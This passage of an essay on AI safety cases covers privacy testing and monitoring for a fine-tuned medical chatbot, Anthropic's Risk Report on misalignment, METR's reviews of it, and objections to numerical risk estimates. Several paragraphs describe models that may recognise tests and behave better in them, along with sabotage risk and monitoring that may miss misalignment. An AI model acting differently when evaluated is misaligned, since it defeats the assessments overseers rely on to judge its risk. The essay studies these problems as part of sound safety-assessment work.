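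For the web text, the company has to rely on filters and attacks. It can remove telephone numbers and addresses before training. Its testers can then give the model the text that comes just before a private detail and check whether it reproduces the detail, as Maricato did with Pythia. If it never does, the 3/n rule limits the failure rate, but only for users who behave like the testers. The company therefore dates the claim and repeats the tests when a stronger attack appears.

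After release, a monitor can compare each answer with a list of the patients' numbers and addresses and block any match. It won't detect a reworded diagnosis. The list is also a new target for thieves. Replacing each ten-digit number with a hash would not protect the numbers much, because a thief could hash all ten billion possible numbers and look for matches.

The company should decide before release what would make it withdraw the claim or the chatbot:

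- If someone reproduces an audit result above ε = 1, the company withdraws the privacy guarantee and takes the chatbot offline until it finds the cause.
- If the maintainers of the privacy library report a fault in a function that the company used, it recalculates ε.
- If a patient's details appear in an answer, it suspends the chatbot and investigates.
- If it wants to publish the weights, or let the chatbot read patients' files, it writes a new case.

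Suppose a tester gets the chatbot to produce a patient's telephone number. The company puts the same questions to the original model, which never saw the patients' messages. If that model produces the number about as often, the number probably came from the web. The theorem about fine-tuning still holds, but the claim about web text is doubtful. If only the fine-tuned model produces the number, the company checks whether it appears in many patients' messages, as a clinic's number would. If it appears in only one patient's messages, a premise is probably false. The patient has lost some privacy in every case except the clinic's number, so the company should suspend the chatbot while it investigates.

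### Cases that developers have published

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI alignment researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. They find that most work on frontier AI consists of testing finished models for anything dangerous. Engineers in other industries start the safety case when they start the design, and revise it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the safety case.

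The medical chatbot example supports this criticism. Before it starts fine-tuning, the company has to decide what counts as one record, how to sample and how much noise to add. If it began its safety case after fine-tuning, it could report that a guarantee was missing, but it would have to retrain the model to add one.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case confirms a decision the developer has already made. They discuss an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence of risk, from the start of development. This answers the objection only if the developer is also willing to record evidence against release.

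Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts so far. Its part on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight main claims. One is that the list of possible threats is sufficient. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that is present across many situations. Anthropic supports this last claim with four subclaims, which concern earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them.

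This multi-legged argument contains no theorem, and the same mistake could affect more than one of its legs. If models recognise tests and behave better in them, the results for earlier and current models could be misleading in the same way. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's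 methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reader who looked only at the top claim would see agreement and miss that an argument from limited capability gets weaker with each more capable model, even if nothing else changes. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

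METR's other reviews of Anthropic's risk reports follow a similar pattern:

- **October 2025.** METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was "very low but not negligible".
- **March 2026.** METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment.
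- **May 2026.** METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development.
- **November 2026.** METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

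Other people cannot fully check these judgements. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review, METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw it were very uncertain what it meant.

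### Objections to putting a number on confidence

Some critics think numerical confidence is premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies do not normally make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. It is therefore unrealistic to ask an auditor to verify such a claim to the nearest percentage point, and Cotra wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence.

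The conclusion's probability can also depend on how the assessor divides the argument into claims. If the conclusion rests on one claim with a probability of 95%, it also gets 95%. If the assessor splits that claim into two parts and gives each 95%, multiplying them gives about 90%, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

Littlewood and Wright support using probabilities but have a related concern. Their model had only six variables, yet it behaved in ways that surprised them, which they noticed because they worked out the formulas. They warn that someone who just typed expert opinions into a program could believe its precise answer without understanding where it came from. Barrett and colleagues also found credible numbers hard to obtain, but they think trying to get them improves a safety case because people have to say which doubts worry them most.

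That benefit doesn't require accurate numbers. Nobody could defend the hospital's figure of 0.016 to two digits. But if a false premise would raise the probability of harm to 0.3, doubt about the premises contributes more risk than the proven bound of 0.001 whenever the chance of a false premise is above about one in 300. Few developers could claim that new training code is less likely than that to contain a false premise, so checking the code is the better use of their time. This would still hold for the hospital if either the 5% chance of a false premise or the 0.3 were ten times too high, but not if both were.
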